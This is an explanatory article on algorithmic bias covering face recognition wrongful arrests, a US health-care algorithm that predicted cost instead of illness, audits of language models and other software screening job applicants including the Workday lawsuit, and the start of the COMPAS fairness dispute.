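In 2024, police in Florence, Kentucky, were looking for someone who had presented an allegedly fraudulent cheque at a bank. Face recognition software matched the suspect to Alain Vizcay Osorio. According to his lawsuit, the department's policy allowed officers to use a match as a lead but not as proof of identity, and the detective, Ryan Kilmer, did not adequately verify Osorio's identity. Police arrested and jailed Osorio. Prosecutors dropped the charges in 2025, after he showed that he had not been at the bank when the cheque was presented.

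ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) reports that on 6 November 2026 a federal judge refused to dismiss the lawsuit. He ruled that the constitution forbids arrests based on "nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". The court has not yet decided whether the detective did what Osorio alleges. The case also does not show that a difference between groups caused the false match, since any algorithm sometimes confuses two people.

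Evidence of where Osorio had been was enough to end the prosecution. If an investigator had looked for it before the arrest, the software's mistake could have ended as a discarded lead. Comparing the photos by eye is a much weaker check, because a search returns the people who look most like the suspect, and an innocent person at the top of the list will often look like a match to a human too.

CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition* reports more than a dozen wrongful arrests linked to facial recognition in recent years. Police in Jacksonville treated possible matches as enough to justify an arrest, according to McConvey's *With wrongful arrests, Jacksonville police show how not to use facial recognition* (2026). A Tennessee woman who spent six months in jail accuses police in North Dakota of doing the same, according to McConvey's *False FRT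 match prompts lawsuit from Tennessee woman* (2026).

British police rely on similar safeguards. The Home Office says a trained operator and then an investigating officer must review every possible match and look for other evidence before acting. But iGuRu.gr's *Αναγνώριση προσώπου στη Βρετανία* (2026), reporting on a warning from the police inspectorate that November, says the people who decide whether a match justifies knocking on someone's door don't always have clear instructions.

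### What newer algorithms have fixed

Missed matches have become much rarer. Grother put a 2004 portrait of himself into a database of 12 million other people and searched for it with ten algorithms. The algorithms found him from photos taken years later, even one in full profile. He expects a leading recent algorithm to succeed every time if the photo is reasonably good and unmanipulated and the picture in the database isn't too old. Very poor images, long gaps in time, injuries and children's faces still cause errors, as do identical twins, who make up about 0.7% of the US population.

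Police benefit from this progress only if they update their software. Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software* reports that the British test used a version from 2020 and that Cognitec had since released several newer ones.

False matches can also be very rare in practice. London's Metropolitan Police uses a different algorithm to compare the faces of passers-by with a list of wanted people. According to POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office, 2,067 of the police system's 2,077 alerts in 2024–25 were correct. That figure covers all groups together.

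Grother's comparison of men born in Poland and Ghana shows that differences between groups remain. The Home Office describes its replacement algorithm as "without bias", but its earlier summary claimed only that police can use it at settings with no significant demographic variation. A measured difference may not be statistically significant if the test is too small to rule out chance. Even the old Cognitec software had no significant gap in false matches at a threshold of 0.85, although the measured rate was 0.6% for Black people and zero for white people. Police could lose the benefit of the new algorithm if they again lowered the threshold to get more leads.

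## A health-care algorithm that predicted cost instead of illness

The people testing face recognition knew which matches were wrong, because two photos either show the same person or they don't. A patient's need for medical help is harder to determine, so a company that wants to predict it has to choose a measurable proxy. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) traced a large racial gap in American health care to the choice of proxy.

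### Who gets extra care

Many US hospitals and insurers run "high-risk care management" programmes, which give people with complicated health problems a dedicated team of nurses and extra primary care appointments. The programmes are expensive, so places are limited, and ideally they would go to the people who would benefit most. Finding those people means estimating how each patient would fare with and without the programme. Health systems usually simplify this by assuming that the people with the greatest needs will benefit most, and they buy software to predict needs. By industry estimates, such software scores about 200 million Americans a year.

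At the hospital in the study, the software gave every patient a risk score. The hospital automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile for enrolment. For those above the 55th, it sent information to their primary care doctors and asked the doctors to consider enrolling them.

Obermeyer and colleagues had much better access than most outside auditors. They could see the algorithm's inputs, what it was predicting, the scores it produced, and what happened to the patients afterwards. Their main sample was 6,079 Black and 43,539 white primary care patients from 2013 to 2015, all insured.

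The researchers asked whether Black and white patients with the same score were equally ill. This tests calibration within groups, but with illness rather than cost as the outcome. At the 97th percentile of scores, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions on average and white patients had 3.8, a difference of 26%. Blood tests and blood pressure readings also showed that, at any given score, Black patients had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia, and higher cholesterol. Judging by earlier research, the difference in blood sugar alone corresponds to a 30% difference in the risk of death.

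The researchers simulated a fairer selection to find out how many places this affected. They took a white patient just above the cutoff and a Black patient just below it, and swapped them if the Black patient had more chronic conditions. They repeated this until the patients on either side of the cutoff were equally ill. The share of Black patients among those identified automatically rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

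The second figure comes from a simulation that used each patient's actual health, which can't be known in advance. It is often misunderstood. *The PALLI-AI Framework*, a checklist for AI tools in palliative care, describes it as the result of correcting the algorithm's target, but when the researchers did change the target, the share rose by much less.

### An accurate prediction of the wrong thing

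The algorithm used a year of a patient's insurance claims, including age, sex, diagnoses, prescriptions and past costs, to predict how much the patient's care would cost the following year. Race was not an input. Hospitals treated the predicted cost as a measure of need.

The algorithm predicted cost about equally well for both groups. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and white patients $4,995; in the top 5% of scores, they cost $35,541 and $34,059. An auditor who compared the scores with recorded costs would have found almost nothing wrong. A constraint on error rates would also have failed to reveal the problem if it counted errors against cost.

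The algorithm was biased because the relationship between cost and illness differed by race. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients cost an average of $1,801 a year less than White patients. Among those with the same specific conditions, the difference was still $1,144.

A made-up example shows how predicting cost produces the gap. Suppose that each chronic condition leads to $2,000 of care a year for a white patient but only $1,600 for a Black patient, who gets less treatment for the same illness. A hospital selects everyone whose predicted cost is at least $8,000. A white patient then qualifies with four conditions, while a Black patient needs five. Making the model more accurate would not help, because this happens even when every cost prediction is exactly right.

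Black patients in the sample cost more on average than white patients, $8,442 a year against $7,540, because they were much sicker, with an average of 1.9 active chronic conditions compared with 1.2. Comparing average spending would therefore not have revealed the algorithm's bias. Leaving race out of the model didn't remove the bias either, because a patient's past costs already reflect how much care they managed to get.

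Black patients may get less care for the same illness for several reasons. Even with insurance, a poorer patient may live far from a clinic, have no car, or be unable to take time off work. Some patients distrust doctors, and some doctors treat Black patients differently. Obermeyer and colleagues cite a trial that randomly assigned Black patients to a Black or a white doctor. Patients assigned to a Black doctor took up more of the recommended preventive care. But where people live and which doctor they see can't fully explain the difference. Newswise summarises a study of Medicaid, the public insurance for people on low incomes, that found racial differences in the use of care even among people who lived in the same zip codes and saw the same professionals.

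How much doctors are paid may also matter. According to Penn LDI's *Black Older Adults With Cancer*, Schwartz, Asch and Werner found in 2025 that eliminating disparities in payments to doctors' practices could substantially narrow racial gaps in the use of care. Lower insurer payments for the same visit would also directly reduce a patient's recorded cost.

### Three targets, three lists of patients

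Predicting cost was a conventional choice. Insurance claims record it precisely, sicker people generally cost more to treat, and one aim of the programmes is to save money. When the Society of Actuaries compared ten widely used algorithms in 2016, it judged their accuracy by how well they predicted cost.

But other targets were available. Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new models on the hospital's data, using the same method and again leaving out race. One predicted total costs, another the "avoidable" costs of emergency visits and hospital stays, and the third the number of chronic conditions that would flare up. The table describes the patients each model put in the top 3% of the data held back from training.

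| Target | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

The models are fairly similar in accuracy. If a hospital switched from predicting total costs to predicting chronic conditions, the patients it selected would account for somewhat less of its spending, but for almost the same share of its avoidable spending. The share of selected patients who are Black would nearly double.

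Which list is right depends on what the programme is for, so the data alone can't settle it. Total cost looks like an odd thing to predict even for a hospital that cares only about money. Obermeyer and colleagues explain that these programmes mainly prevent the sudden crises that put people in hospital, and that they increase spending on primary care and help at home, so they don't reduce every kind of cost.

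Chronic conditions are an imperfect target too. A condition enters the records only after somebody diagnoses it, and Black patients in the sample had fewer outpatient visits than white patients despite being sicker. A model trained on diagnoses could therefore still underestimate the needs of people who rarely see a doctor. *The PALLI-AI Framework* warns of an extreme version of this problem in palliative care, because most people who need that care never receive it. A model trained to predict who received palliative care would learn to predict who had access to it.

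A developer may be able to spot a bad target before using it. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care* tests a measure called AEquity, based on how readily a model can learn from each group's data. The measure differed significantly between Black and white patients among those with the highest predicted total costs, but not among those with the most predicted chronic conditions. Among lower-risk patients, the racial differences remained. The test also requires someone to think of a better target for comparison.

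### The manufacturer and the regulators

Obermeyer and colleagues contacted the algorithm's manufacturer after finishing their analysis. The company repeated the analysis on 3.7 million commercially insured patients and got the same result. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. The researchers and the company then tried a new target that combined health with cost, without changing the data, inputs or training process. This reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758 conditions. The new target was still experimental when the study was published, but the researchers and the company hoped to build it into a future version of the algorithm. The researchers also offered other developers free help with removing bias, according to NIHCM, the foundation that funded the study.

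The article did not name the manufacturer, but it was soon identified as Optum, part of the insurance group UnitedHealth. In a public statement quoted by Healthcare Finance News, Optum thanked the researchers for confirming that its model was "highly predictive of cost" but called their conclusions misleading. It said the model was meant to be just one of many pieces of information used to select patients.

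Nobody disputed that the model predicted cost well. Optum also said that people were supposed to use more than the score, but the extra information did little to correct the scores at this hospital. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. If the hospital had picked patients at random from those with similar scores, the share would have been 18.3%, and the difference is not statistically significant. If it had enrolled the patients with the most predicted chronic conditions, 29.2% would have been Black, and the programme would have covered 7.6% of all active chronic conditions instead of 3.3%. These simulations ignore some of the practical reasons why people don't enrol, so a real programme would probably gain less.

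New York's financial and health regulators wrote to UnitedHealth on 25 October 2019, the day after the study appeared online. They told the company to either show that the algorithm, Impact Pro, was not racially discriminatory or stop using it, according to the Star Tribune's *Regulators probe racial bias with UnitedHealth algorithm*. They called the results unlawful in New York "whether intentional or not", according to Fierce Healthcare's *New York insurance regulator to probe Optum algorithm for racial bias*. California's attorney general later began a statewide inquiry into health-care algorithms.

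Federal action came more slowly. In early 2024 the agency that runs Medicare, the public insurance for older people, told private insurers that offer Medicare plans that before using an algorithm, they should make sure it would not perpetuate or worsen bias. Fierce Healthcare's *As AI adoption in healthcare grows, Senate lawmakers weigh regulation, payment approaches* reports that Michelle Mello, a health law professor at Stanford, welcomed this but told senators that insurers needed clearer guidance on what proper use meant.

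Since then, the federal government has been narrowing its requirements for AI in health care, according to Runquist's *Four Imperatives for US Health Systems Governing Racial Bias in Health Care* (2026). He argues that health-system leaders have the most direct power over these tools because they decide what to buy, and he offers them a checklist for auditing a product before purchase and sample contract clauses. Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias* describes a study in which many US hospitals did not test their predictive models for accuracy on their own patients, and even more did not test them for bias. Hospitals that built their own models were more likely to test them than those that used models from their records supplier.

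### What health systems predict now

Cost and hospital use remain common prediction targets. Sheth, Anders and colleagues (2026) write in *Comparing Alternative Approaches to Care Management Prioritization* that US Medicaid programmes typically select patients by predicted cost or by predicted emergency and hospital visits. *Predicting high-cost healthcare users* presents Norwegian models that predict which adults will be expensive to treat, and suggests using them to direct preventive care.

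Some newer scores start from illness instead. *Increasing access to care through digital health for the Medicaid population* reports that OSF HealthCare, a US hospital group, assigns patients to its digital programmes using a score that includes how many conditions they have, but also how often they were in hospital in the past year. In *Charlson comorbidity health analytics*, Charlson, Wells and Hollenberg (2026) add up 38 chronic conditions, weighted by importance. They judge the score by how well it predicts hospital admissions and high costs, so spending is still part of how they measure success.

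Sheth and colleagues question the assumption behind all of these scores that the people in greatest need will benefit most. A comatose patient on a ventilator will be very expensive to treat but can't benefit much from a care coordinator. Someone who has just started insulin, or whose insurer has refused to pay for a prescription, may cost less and benefit far more. They therefore trained a model to predict how much the programme would reduce each patient's emergency and hospital visits. When they ranked the same patients by predicted risk and by predicted benefit, the top thirds of the two rankings overlapped by only 20%.

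They tested the new ranking on 9,266 Medicaid patients in Washington State in 2024. Some clinics switched to it, while others kept ranking patients by risk. At the clinics that switched, patients made 92 fewer emergency and hospital visits per 1,000 patient-months than expected, a reduction of about half. That is a very large effect for a programme that reached fewer than a third of the patients. The clinics were not chosen at random, and four of the five authors work for Waymark, the company that ran the programme and may profit from the algorithm. The estimated reduction was 65 visits for Black patients and 106 for white patients, but the figures are too imprecise to show that the effect differed.

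Even this model measured benefit in visits avoided, and it ranked only patients in the top 30% for predicted emergency and hospital use. It might therefore leave out a seriously ill person who stays away from hospitals.

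## Hiring: from Amazon's résumé scorer to language models

Employers that screen applicants with software face much the same problem as the hospitals. Nobody can observe in advance who would do a job well, so the software has to predict something else. The most famous failure is Amazon's résumé-scoring tool, which Reuters revealed in October 2018 and which the company had abandoned. According to ITPro's *Workday hit with claims its AI hiring systems are discriminatory*, Amazon trained the model on a decade of its own hiring data. The model favoured men and marked down applicants whose CVs mentioned an all-women college. Reuters reported that it also penalised the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain".

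Amazon edited the model to ignore those terms, but could not be sure that its scores wouldn't still depend on sex through other clues. Résumés contain many such clues, which is a case of redundant encoding. The model also favoured verbs such as "executed" and "captured", which Reuters said were more common on male engineers' résumés. Deleting every word that one sex uses more often would leave little text, and some of those words may be useful evidence of an applicant's experience.

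Reuters relied on anonymous sources, and Amazon has not published the model, its data or its error rates. Amazon said its recruiters never used the tool to evaluate candidates, while Reuters's sources said recruiters had looked at its recommendations. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether any woman lost a job because of the tool.

Even the cause of the bias is unclear. ITPro writes that the data showed a tendency to hire men, whereas Reuters emphasised that most of the résumés came from men, which is a different problem. If the model was trained to predict whom Amazon hired, and Amazon had hired 10% of the men who applied and 5% of the women, the model would have learned to mark women down however many of them applied. If Amazon had hired both at the same rate, a shortage of women's résumés would not by itself have taught the model to do so. But if the model scored applicants by their resemblance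 to past ones, the word "women's" could have counted against someone because it was rare.

### The same résumé under two names

Researchers can test an employer's decisions without access to its data. In a paired-résumé experiment, they invent applicants with equivalent qualifications, apply for real jobs under different names, and count how often each kind of name gets a callback. Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan did this with job advertisements in Boston and Chicago, and reported in 2004 that applicants with distinctively white names got 50% more callbacks than those with distinctively Black names.

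The researchers don't need to know who would have done the job well, as they would to calculate a true positive rate, because the qualifications don't depend on the name. But the method covers only the first step of hiring, and a name can also suggest someone's education or income.

Kline, Rose and Walters (2022) ran the largest recent version of this experiment, sending about 83,000 applications to 108 Fortune 500 companies. A distinctively Black name lowered the chance of hearing back by 2.1 percentage points, as Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) note in *Before a Human Reads the Name*. They also cite a review of more than 140 such experiments in 30 countries, which found racial discrimination in hiring to be widespread and little changed over time.

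### Fourteen language models as recruiters

A large language model (LLM), the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can read a résumé and recommend what to do with it. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, ran a paired-résumé experiment on 14 LLMs. They took about 6,000 real advertisements for entry-level jobs in the US and created four pairs of candidates for each, 24,024 pairs in all. The two candidates in a pair had the same education, work history, age and sex, but one had a distinctively white name and the other a distinctively Black one. Each model was told to act as a hiring manager and answer "yes" or "no" on whether to invite the candidate to a phone interview.

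Only pairs that get two different answers contribute to the gap. If b is the number of pairs in which only the white-named candidate gets a yes, and c the number in which only the Black-named candidate does, then

gap = 100 × (b − c) / 24,024 percentage points.

For GPT-3.5-turbo, released by OpenAI in 2023, b was 953 and c was 443, which gives a gap of 2.12 points in favour of white names. To check whether chance could explain a gap, Gao and colleagues calculated

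χ² = (|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c).

If names made no difference on average, this number would exceed 3.84 only about 5% of the time. For GPT-3.5-turbo it is 186.

The table gives nine of the 14 models. Positive gaps favour white names or men, and chance could explain the gaps in brackets.

| Model | Year | Answered yes | Only white name got yes | Only Black name got yes | Race gap, points | Gender gap, points |
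|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 2023 | 91% | 953 | 443 | +2.12 | +1.92 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 2024 | 25% | 1,099 | 1,183 | (−0.35) | −5.80 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 2024 | 48% | 381 | 527 | −0.61 | −1.85 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2024 | 42% | 1,460 | 2,183 | −3.01 | −0.84 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 2024 | 52% | 428 | 467 | (−0.16) | −0.53 |
| GPT-oss-120b | 2025 | 13% | 1,382 | 1,421 | (−0.16) | −0.68 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 2025 | 44% | 985 | 1,234 | −1.04 | −2.12 |
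| GPT-5.4-mini | 2026 | 78% | 871 | 904 | (−0.14) | (+0.11) |
| GLM-5.1 | 2026 | 65% | 511 | 895 | −1.60 | −0.67 |

Nine of the 13 models from 2024 or later significantly favoured Black names, by 0.4 to 3.0 points, and the other four had no significant gap. Two of the nine results are no longer significant after a correction for testing so many models. Gao and colleagues also compared men with women in 13 of the models. GPT-3.5-turbo was the only one that favoured men, and ten of the 12 newer models favoured women.

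Gao and colleagues write that GPT-3.5-turbo's race gap exceeds the one among human employers, which they put at 1.6 points. It is about the same as the 2.1 points that Keita and colleagues cite. But GPT-3.5-turbo answered yes to 91% of candidates, while employers in the 2004 experiment called back fewer than one applicant in ten. A two-point gap is small compared with 91%, but would be a large share of a selective employer's callbacks.

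### How far the reversal can be trusted

GPT-3.5-turbo is the only model from 2023 in the experiment, so the contrast between generations depends on it alone. Not all early models treated women the way it did. In *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo (2026) tested seven models of about that age, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, on 120 résumés under different names or pronouns. On average, the models were 14% more likely to hire a woman than an otherwise identical man, so a preference for women was not new in 2024.

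A model can have a gap near zero and still respond to names. GPT-5.4-mini gave different answers to the two candidates in 1,775 pairs, more than GPT-3.5-turbo did, but the differences nearly cancelled out. GPT-oss-120b answered yes to only 13% of candidates, and in nearly half of those cases it rejected the same candidate under the other name. Some of these differences may be random. Gao and colleagues set the models to choose their most likely answer every time, but Keita and colleagues point out that this setting doesn't guarantee identical answers to identical prompts. Gao and colleagues don't report repeating any prompts, which would show how much of the difference the names caused.

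Averages can also hide a gap that runs in opposite directions for men and women. Keita and colleagues describe an earlier experiment with about 361,000 résumés, in which a GPT model gave higher scores to women and lower scores to Black men. Gao and colleagues combine men and women and report only one race gap per model.

Small effects may not show up when a model can only answer accept or reject. Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026) tested this in *Can AI Judge You?* by removing qualifications from résumés or adding them. Removing three required qualifications from a software engineer's résumé lowered the average score from one model, MiniMax-M3, from 72 to 59.5 out of 100, while adding three desirable ones instead raised it to 81. Yet the same model shortlisted every version when it could only accept or reject. A name that lowered a score by a few points could easily leave that decision unchanged.

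Gao and colleagues also gave the models in their experiment little information. The job advertisement listed the company, job title, location and date, but didn't describe the work. The name was the only clue to race, whereas real applicants may also mention a college or a professional society. They switched off reasoning in GPT-5.4-mini, so they didn't test how it decides with reasoning on. Most of the models they tested from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI were smaller or faster versions, such as "mini" and "Haiku", rather than the companies' largest models.

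### Why other audits find different gaps

In a November 2026 experiment, Keita and colleagues found a salary gap that favoured men. They took 2,484 anonymised résumés and made 12 versions of each, one for a man and one for a woman from each of six ethnic groups. Five models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini, estimated what salary each candidate should get. Each model did this in two roles, as an ordinary recruiter and as a senior expert with fairness training. In all ten combinations of model and role, the average estimate was 1.0% to 2.8% higher for the male versions.

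But the versions differed in more than names. One candidate appeared as "Mrs. Emily Walker (she/her)", an "understanding" professional, and as "Mr. Ryan Allen (he/him)", a "technical" one. Keita and colleagues therefore ran a smaller experiment with 300 résumés and four of the models, in which they also gave the male name the wording from the female version and vice versa. This splits the total gap into two parts:

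total gap = effect of name, title and pronouns + effect of descriptive words.

With DeepSeek as the ordinary recruiter, a man's name, title and pronouns raised the salary estimate by 1.47% and male-coded words raised it by another 1.03%, for a total of 2.50%. With GPT-4o-mini, the words also added 1.03%, but the man's name, title and pronouns lowered the estimate by 0.41%, a decrease that could be due to chance. The male-coded words raised the estimate for every model in both roles, while the name, title and pronouns had a significant effect in only half the cases.

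This explains part of the disagreement with Gao and colleagues, who found that GPT-4o-mini favours women when only the name changes. Keita and colleagues found no sign that a man's name raises its salary estimates. The gap in favour of men appeared when the descriptions changed as well as the names. Whether an employer should count that gap as bias depends on whether the word "technical" conveys relevant information about the candidate.

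Audit results also depend on which decision the model is asked to make. The models that Gerszberg and colleagues tested were, as a group, more likely to hire women than men, but most recommended lower pay for women. An audit of callbacks alone would have missed this pay gap, which was less than three cents on the dollar overall.

Results for race are less consistent. Keita and colleagues had models act as ordinary recruiters and compared pairs of ethnic groups. For GPT-3.5, 19 of 30 differences were significant, but none were for Llama. The résumés hinted at ethnicity through affiliations and languages as well as names. When asked to identify ethnicity from these hints, the models recognised the white versions as white only 8% of the time. In most other cases, they answered that they couldn't tell. The results are therefore hard to compare with a test that contrasts distinctively white and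 Black names.

Roy and colleagues, also writing in November 2026, tested four recent models on 14 jobs in India. They compared surnames from legally protected castes and tribes with other surnames and found no significant difference in scores or shortlisting. Some individual scores still differed sharply. GPT-oss-120b gave "Pooja Nadar" 55 points and "Pooja Duraisamy" 78 for the same résumé, although both had scored 85 before it was weakened. Roy and colleagues picked out such examples afterwards, so the examples don't show how common the problem is, but they are consistent with the results of Gao and colleagues, in which the same model had no average gap but gave many conflicting answers.

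Karvonen and Marks (2025) found the largest gaps in favour of Black and female candidates. In simple tests, telling a model not to discriminate removed the bias. When they added realistic context, such as a description of the company and an instruction to accept only the best applicants, the bias returned, and interview rates differed by up to 12 percentage points. Most of the newer models in Gao and colleagues' experiment were biased in the same direction, but the largest race gap there was about a quarter of that size. The more selective task might explain the larger gap, since it can put more candidates near the cutoff, where a small preference changes the decision. No one has yet tested this explanation by running both prompts on the same models and candidates.

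Context can also push a model the other way. In *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs*, Kitahara and Yamaguchi (2026) changed the wording of a job advertisement and asked six small models how well the job suited a candidate. Words such as "competitive" and "decisive" lowered women's scores, and phrases such as "seamless cultural fit" lowered the scores of candidates who weren't white. The prompts stated each candidate's sex or race outright, which few résumés do, so the effects in practice may be smaller.

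### Training or the prompt

In pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next word in an enormous collection of text. Developers then train it further to give answers that people, or other models, consider helpful and harmless. Gao and colleagues suggest that GPT-3.5-turbo learned a preference for white names from its pretraining text, that later training pushed newer models too far in the opposite direction, and that developers have since become better at finding the balance.

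This is plausible, but they did not test it. OpenAI's successive models differ in many ways besides their later training, including their pretraining text. A direct test would run the same experiment on one model before and after its later training, then vary that training while keeping the rest fixed.

Gao and colleagues also argue that a common mechanism may explain both the race and gender gaps, because models that favour white names tend to favour men too. However, the correlation between the two gaps is about 0.3 across the 13 models with both figures, and close to zero without GPT-3.5-turbo. Llama-3.1-8B had the largest preference for Black names and only a modest one for women. Claude 3 Haiku had by far the largest preference for women and no significant race gap.

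The effect of the prompt is much better established, because researchers can change the prompt without changing the model. Kitahara and Yamaguchi varied the advertisement, and Karvonen and Marks varied the context. When Keita and colleagues told models to base the salary only on the name, with the rest of the résumé still included, the gap between men and women widened in eight of ten cases. Asking models to play a senior expert with fairness training widened the gap for some and narrowed it for others.

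No instruction has reliably removed the bias. Gerszberg and colleagues told models either to treat everyone fairly or to explain their decisions, and neither instruction worked consistently. Asking for explanations also made the models up to 40% less likely to hire any given candidate. An employer that changes its prompt may therefore change both how many people it rejects and which groups they belong to, and an audit of the same model with a different prompt won't reveal this.

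The order of the résumés can matter even more than the names. When Roy and colleagues asked four models to choose the better of two candidates, all four picked the stronger candidate significantly more often when that person's résumé came second. Two of the models picked the stronger candidate less than half the time when that person's résumé came first. This doesn't necessarily disadvantage any particular group, but a company that always lists applicants in the same order could systematically favor some of them.

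### Mobley v. Workday

The most important American lawsuit over hiring software is against Workday, whose programs many large employers use to handle applications. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued the company in February 2023. He says he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday and never got one. Dayton's BIN 1340 (2026) reports in *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* that some rejections allegedly came within hours, which the plaintiffs take as a sign that no person had read the applications.

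Mobley alleges that the software learned from biased data. According to Fisher Phillips' *AI Workplace Screener Faces Bias Lawsuit*, he also alleges that it could infer his race from his historically Black college, his age from his graduation year, and his disabilities from personality tests. The plaintiffs now say that Workday trains its software on information about employers' existing staff. Such training could reproduce past hiring patterns, as Amazon's tool did, but Workday denies the claim. The company says its products assess only qualifications and that its customers decide whom to reject.

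The court has not found that Workday discriminated against anyone. Its rulings so far concern who can sue, under which laws, and whether the allegations, if true, would be enough for a case.

The judge, Rita Lin, dismissed the lawsuit in January 2024 because Mobley had not shown how Workday could count as an employment agency. He filed a new complaint, and in July 2024, according to the law firm Proskauer, she accepted that Workday might be liable as an agent of the employers, since they had allegedly delegated to it the job of rejecting or advancing candidates. She dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination but allowed most of the disparate-impact claims, which don't require intent.

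On 16 May 2025 she let the age claim proceed as a nationwide collective action, which people can join if they choose. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) notes that the legal standard at this stage is low. Mobley needed to allege a common policy, and the judge found one in Workday's use of AI to "score, sort, rank, or screen applicants". Workday could challenge the collective action again after both sides had gathered evidence.

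In March 2026, Lin rejected Workday's argument that the federal age discrimination law lets employees, but not applicants, bring disparate-impact claims. She also dismissed some claims under California law and one plaintiff's disability claim, but according to HR Dive (2026) she let the plaintiffs try again. They added an allegation that the software uses gaps in employment and patterns of medical leave, which can indicate illness.

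That was enough for the disability claim to continue. Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026) reports that on 22 June Lin also ruled that California law can apply to applicants outside California because Workday allegedly acted from its headquarters in the state. She dismissed a claim about Asian American applicants because the plaintiffs had not followed the right procedure to add it, so that ruling doesn't settle whether the software harmed those applicants.

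In September, the plaintiffs asked to represent much larger groups in a class action over race, sex, age and disability. Workday opposed this on 10 November 2026 and asked the judge to break up the age collective, which more than 15,000 people have joined. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday argues that the lawsuit combines three different features, which two companies built on different data and which each employer switches on and configures for itself. Workday also says there is no evidence that its AI scored most of the people who joined.

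Workday also argues that the plaintiffs describe the same outcomes, rejection or silence, at 112 employers that had switched on one of the features and at nearly 500 that had not. But people who join such a lawsuit have usually had bad experiences, so their accounts can't show how often each kind of employer rejects older applicants. A proper comparison would need rejection rates by age, and Workday says the data the two sides exchanged don't include age. The plaintiffs' expert did not analyse rejections by age and, according to Workday, declined to give an opinion on what caused the rejections.

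Even if recruiters make the decisions, as Workday argues, its software may still influence them. Kitahara and Yamaguchi cite an experiment in which 528 people screened résumés with a simulated AI that preferred some races to others. They followed its recommendations up to 90% of the time, even when it was moderately biased. Whether Workday's customers rely on its scores as much is still in dispute.

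Lin will hear both of Workday's requests on 9 March 2027. If she allows the class action, a trial would still have to determine whether the software disadvantaged any group.

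## COMPAS and the conflict between definitions of fairness

The lawyers in the Workday case are still arguing without rejection rates by age. The dispute over COMPAS, a risk score used in Florida's courts, began with much better evidence, because journalists obtained the scores, race and later criminal records of thousands of defendants. The two sides mostly agreed on the numbers but disagreed about whether the score was biased. Within months, researchers proved that the two sides' definitions of fairness are almost always incompatible.

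### What the score predicts

COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions) is a commercial program that estimates how likely a defendant is to reoffend. Northpointe, now Equivant, developed it. The scores are based on 137 questions, which defendants answer or staff fill in from criminal records. ProPublica, a non-profit news organisation, reported in 2016 that the formula uses education and employment, but that Northpointe kept the exact calculation secret.

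The main COMPAS score runs from 1 to 10, with 1 to 4 labelled "low", 5 to 7 "medium" and 8 to 10 "high". Northpointe's guide for practitioners says the score predicts a new misdemeanour or felony within two years. Separate scores estimate the risk of a violent offence and of failing to appear in court.

US courts use risk scores like these at every stage of a criminal case, starting with setting bond. At the time of ProPublica's investigation, a Justice Department agency encouraged their use, although Attorney General Eric Holder had warned in 2014 that the scores might be introducing bias. Broward County, Florida, mainly used COMPAS to help decide whether to release people before trial. How much the score influenced judges is less clear. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (Barenstein, 2019) cites research by Cowgill that found a noticeable effect where the label changes, such as between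 low and medium.

### One set of mistakes, two percentages

ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes how its journalists tested the algorithm. They requested the scores of everyone Broward County had assessed in 2013 and 2014, and kept those of the 11,757 people assessed before trial. They then searched criminal records up to 1 April 2016 for new offences, matching people by name and date of birth. They checked a random sample of 400 cases and found that 3.75% had been matched incorrectly.

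The comparison of mistakes covers 7,214 people of all races, whom the journalists meant to follow for two years. They counted a new arrest in that time as reoffending, but ignored traffic tickets and arrests for missing a court hearing. They also combined the medium and high labels into one "higher risk" category, so a false positive is someone in that category who did not reoffend.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
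|---|---|---|
| Reoffended, higher risk | 1,369 | 505 |
| Reoffended, low risk | 532 | 461 |
| Did not reoffend, higher risk | 805 | 349 |
| Did not reoffend, low risk | 990 | 1,139 |
| Base rate | 51% | 39% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 48% |
| Positive predictive value | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica concluded that COMPAS was biased against Black defendants. Among people who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have a higher-risk label. Among those who did, white defendants were much more likely than Black defendants to have a low-risk label.

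Northpointe replied that a higher-risk label meant about the same thing for both groups, since 63% of the Black defendants and 59% of the white defendants with that label reoffended. Both sides were counting the same mistakes, but as shares of different groups. The 805 Black defendants wrongly labeled higher-risk were 45% of the 1,795 Black defendants who did not reoffend, but 37% of the 2,174 who got the label. The 349 white defendants wrongly labeled higher-risk were 23% of the 1,488 white defendants who did not reoffend, but 41% of the 854 who got the label. ProPublica's percentage matters to a defendant who won't reoffend, because it is the chance of getting the wrong label, while a judge who sees the label needs Northpointe's to know what it means.

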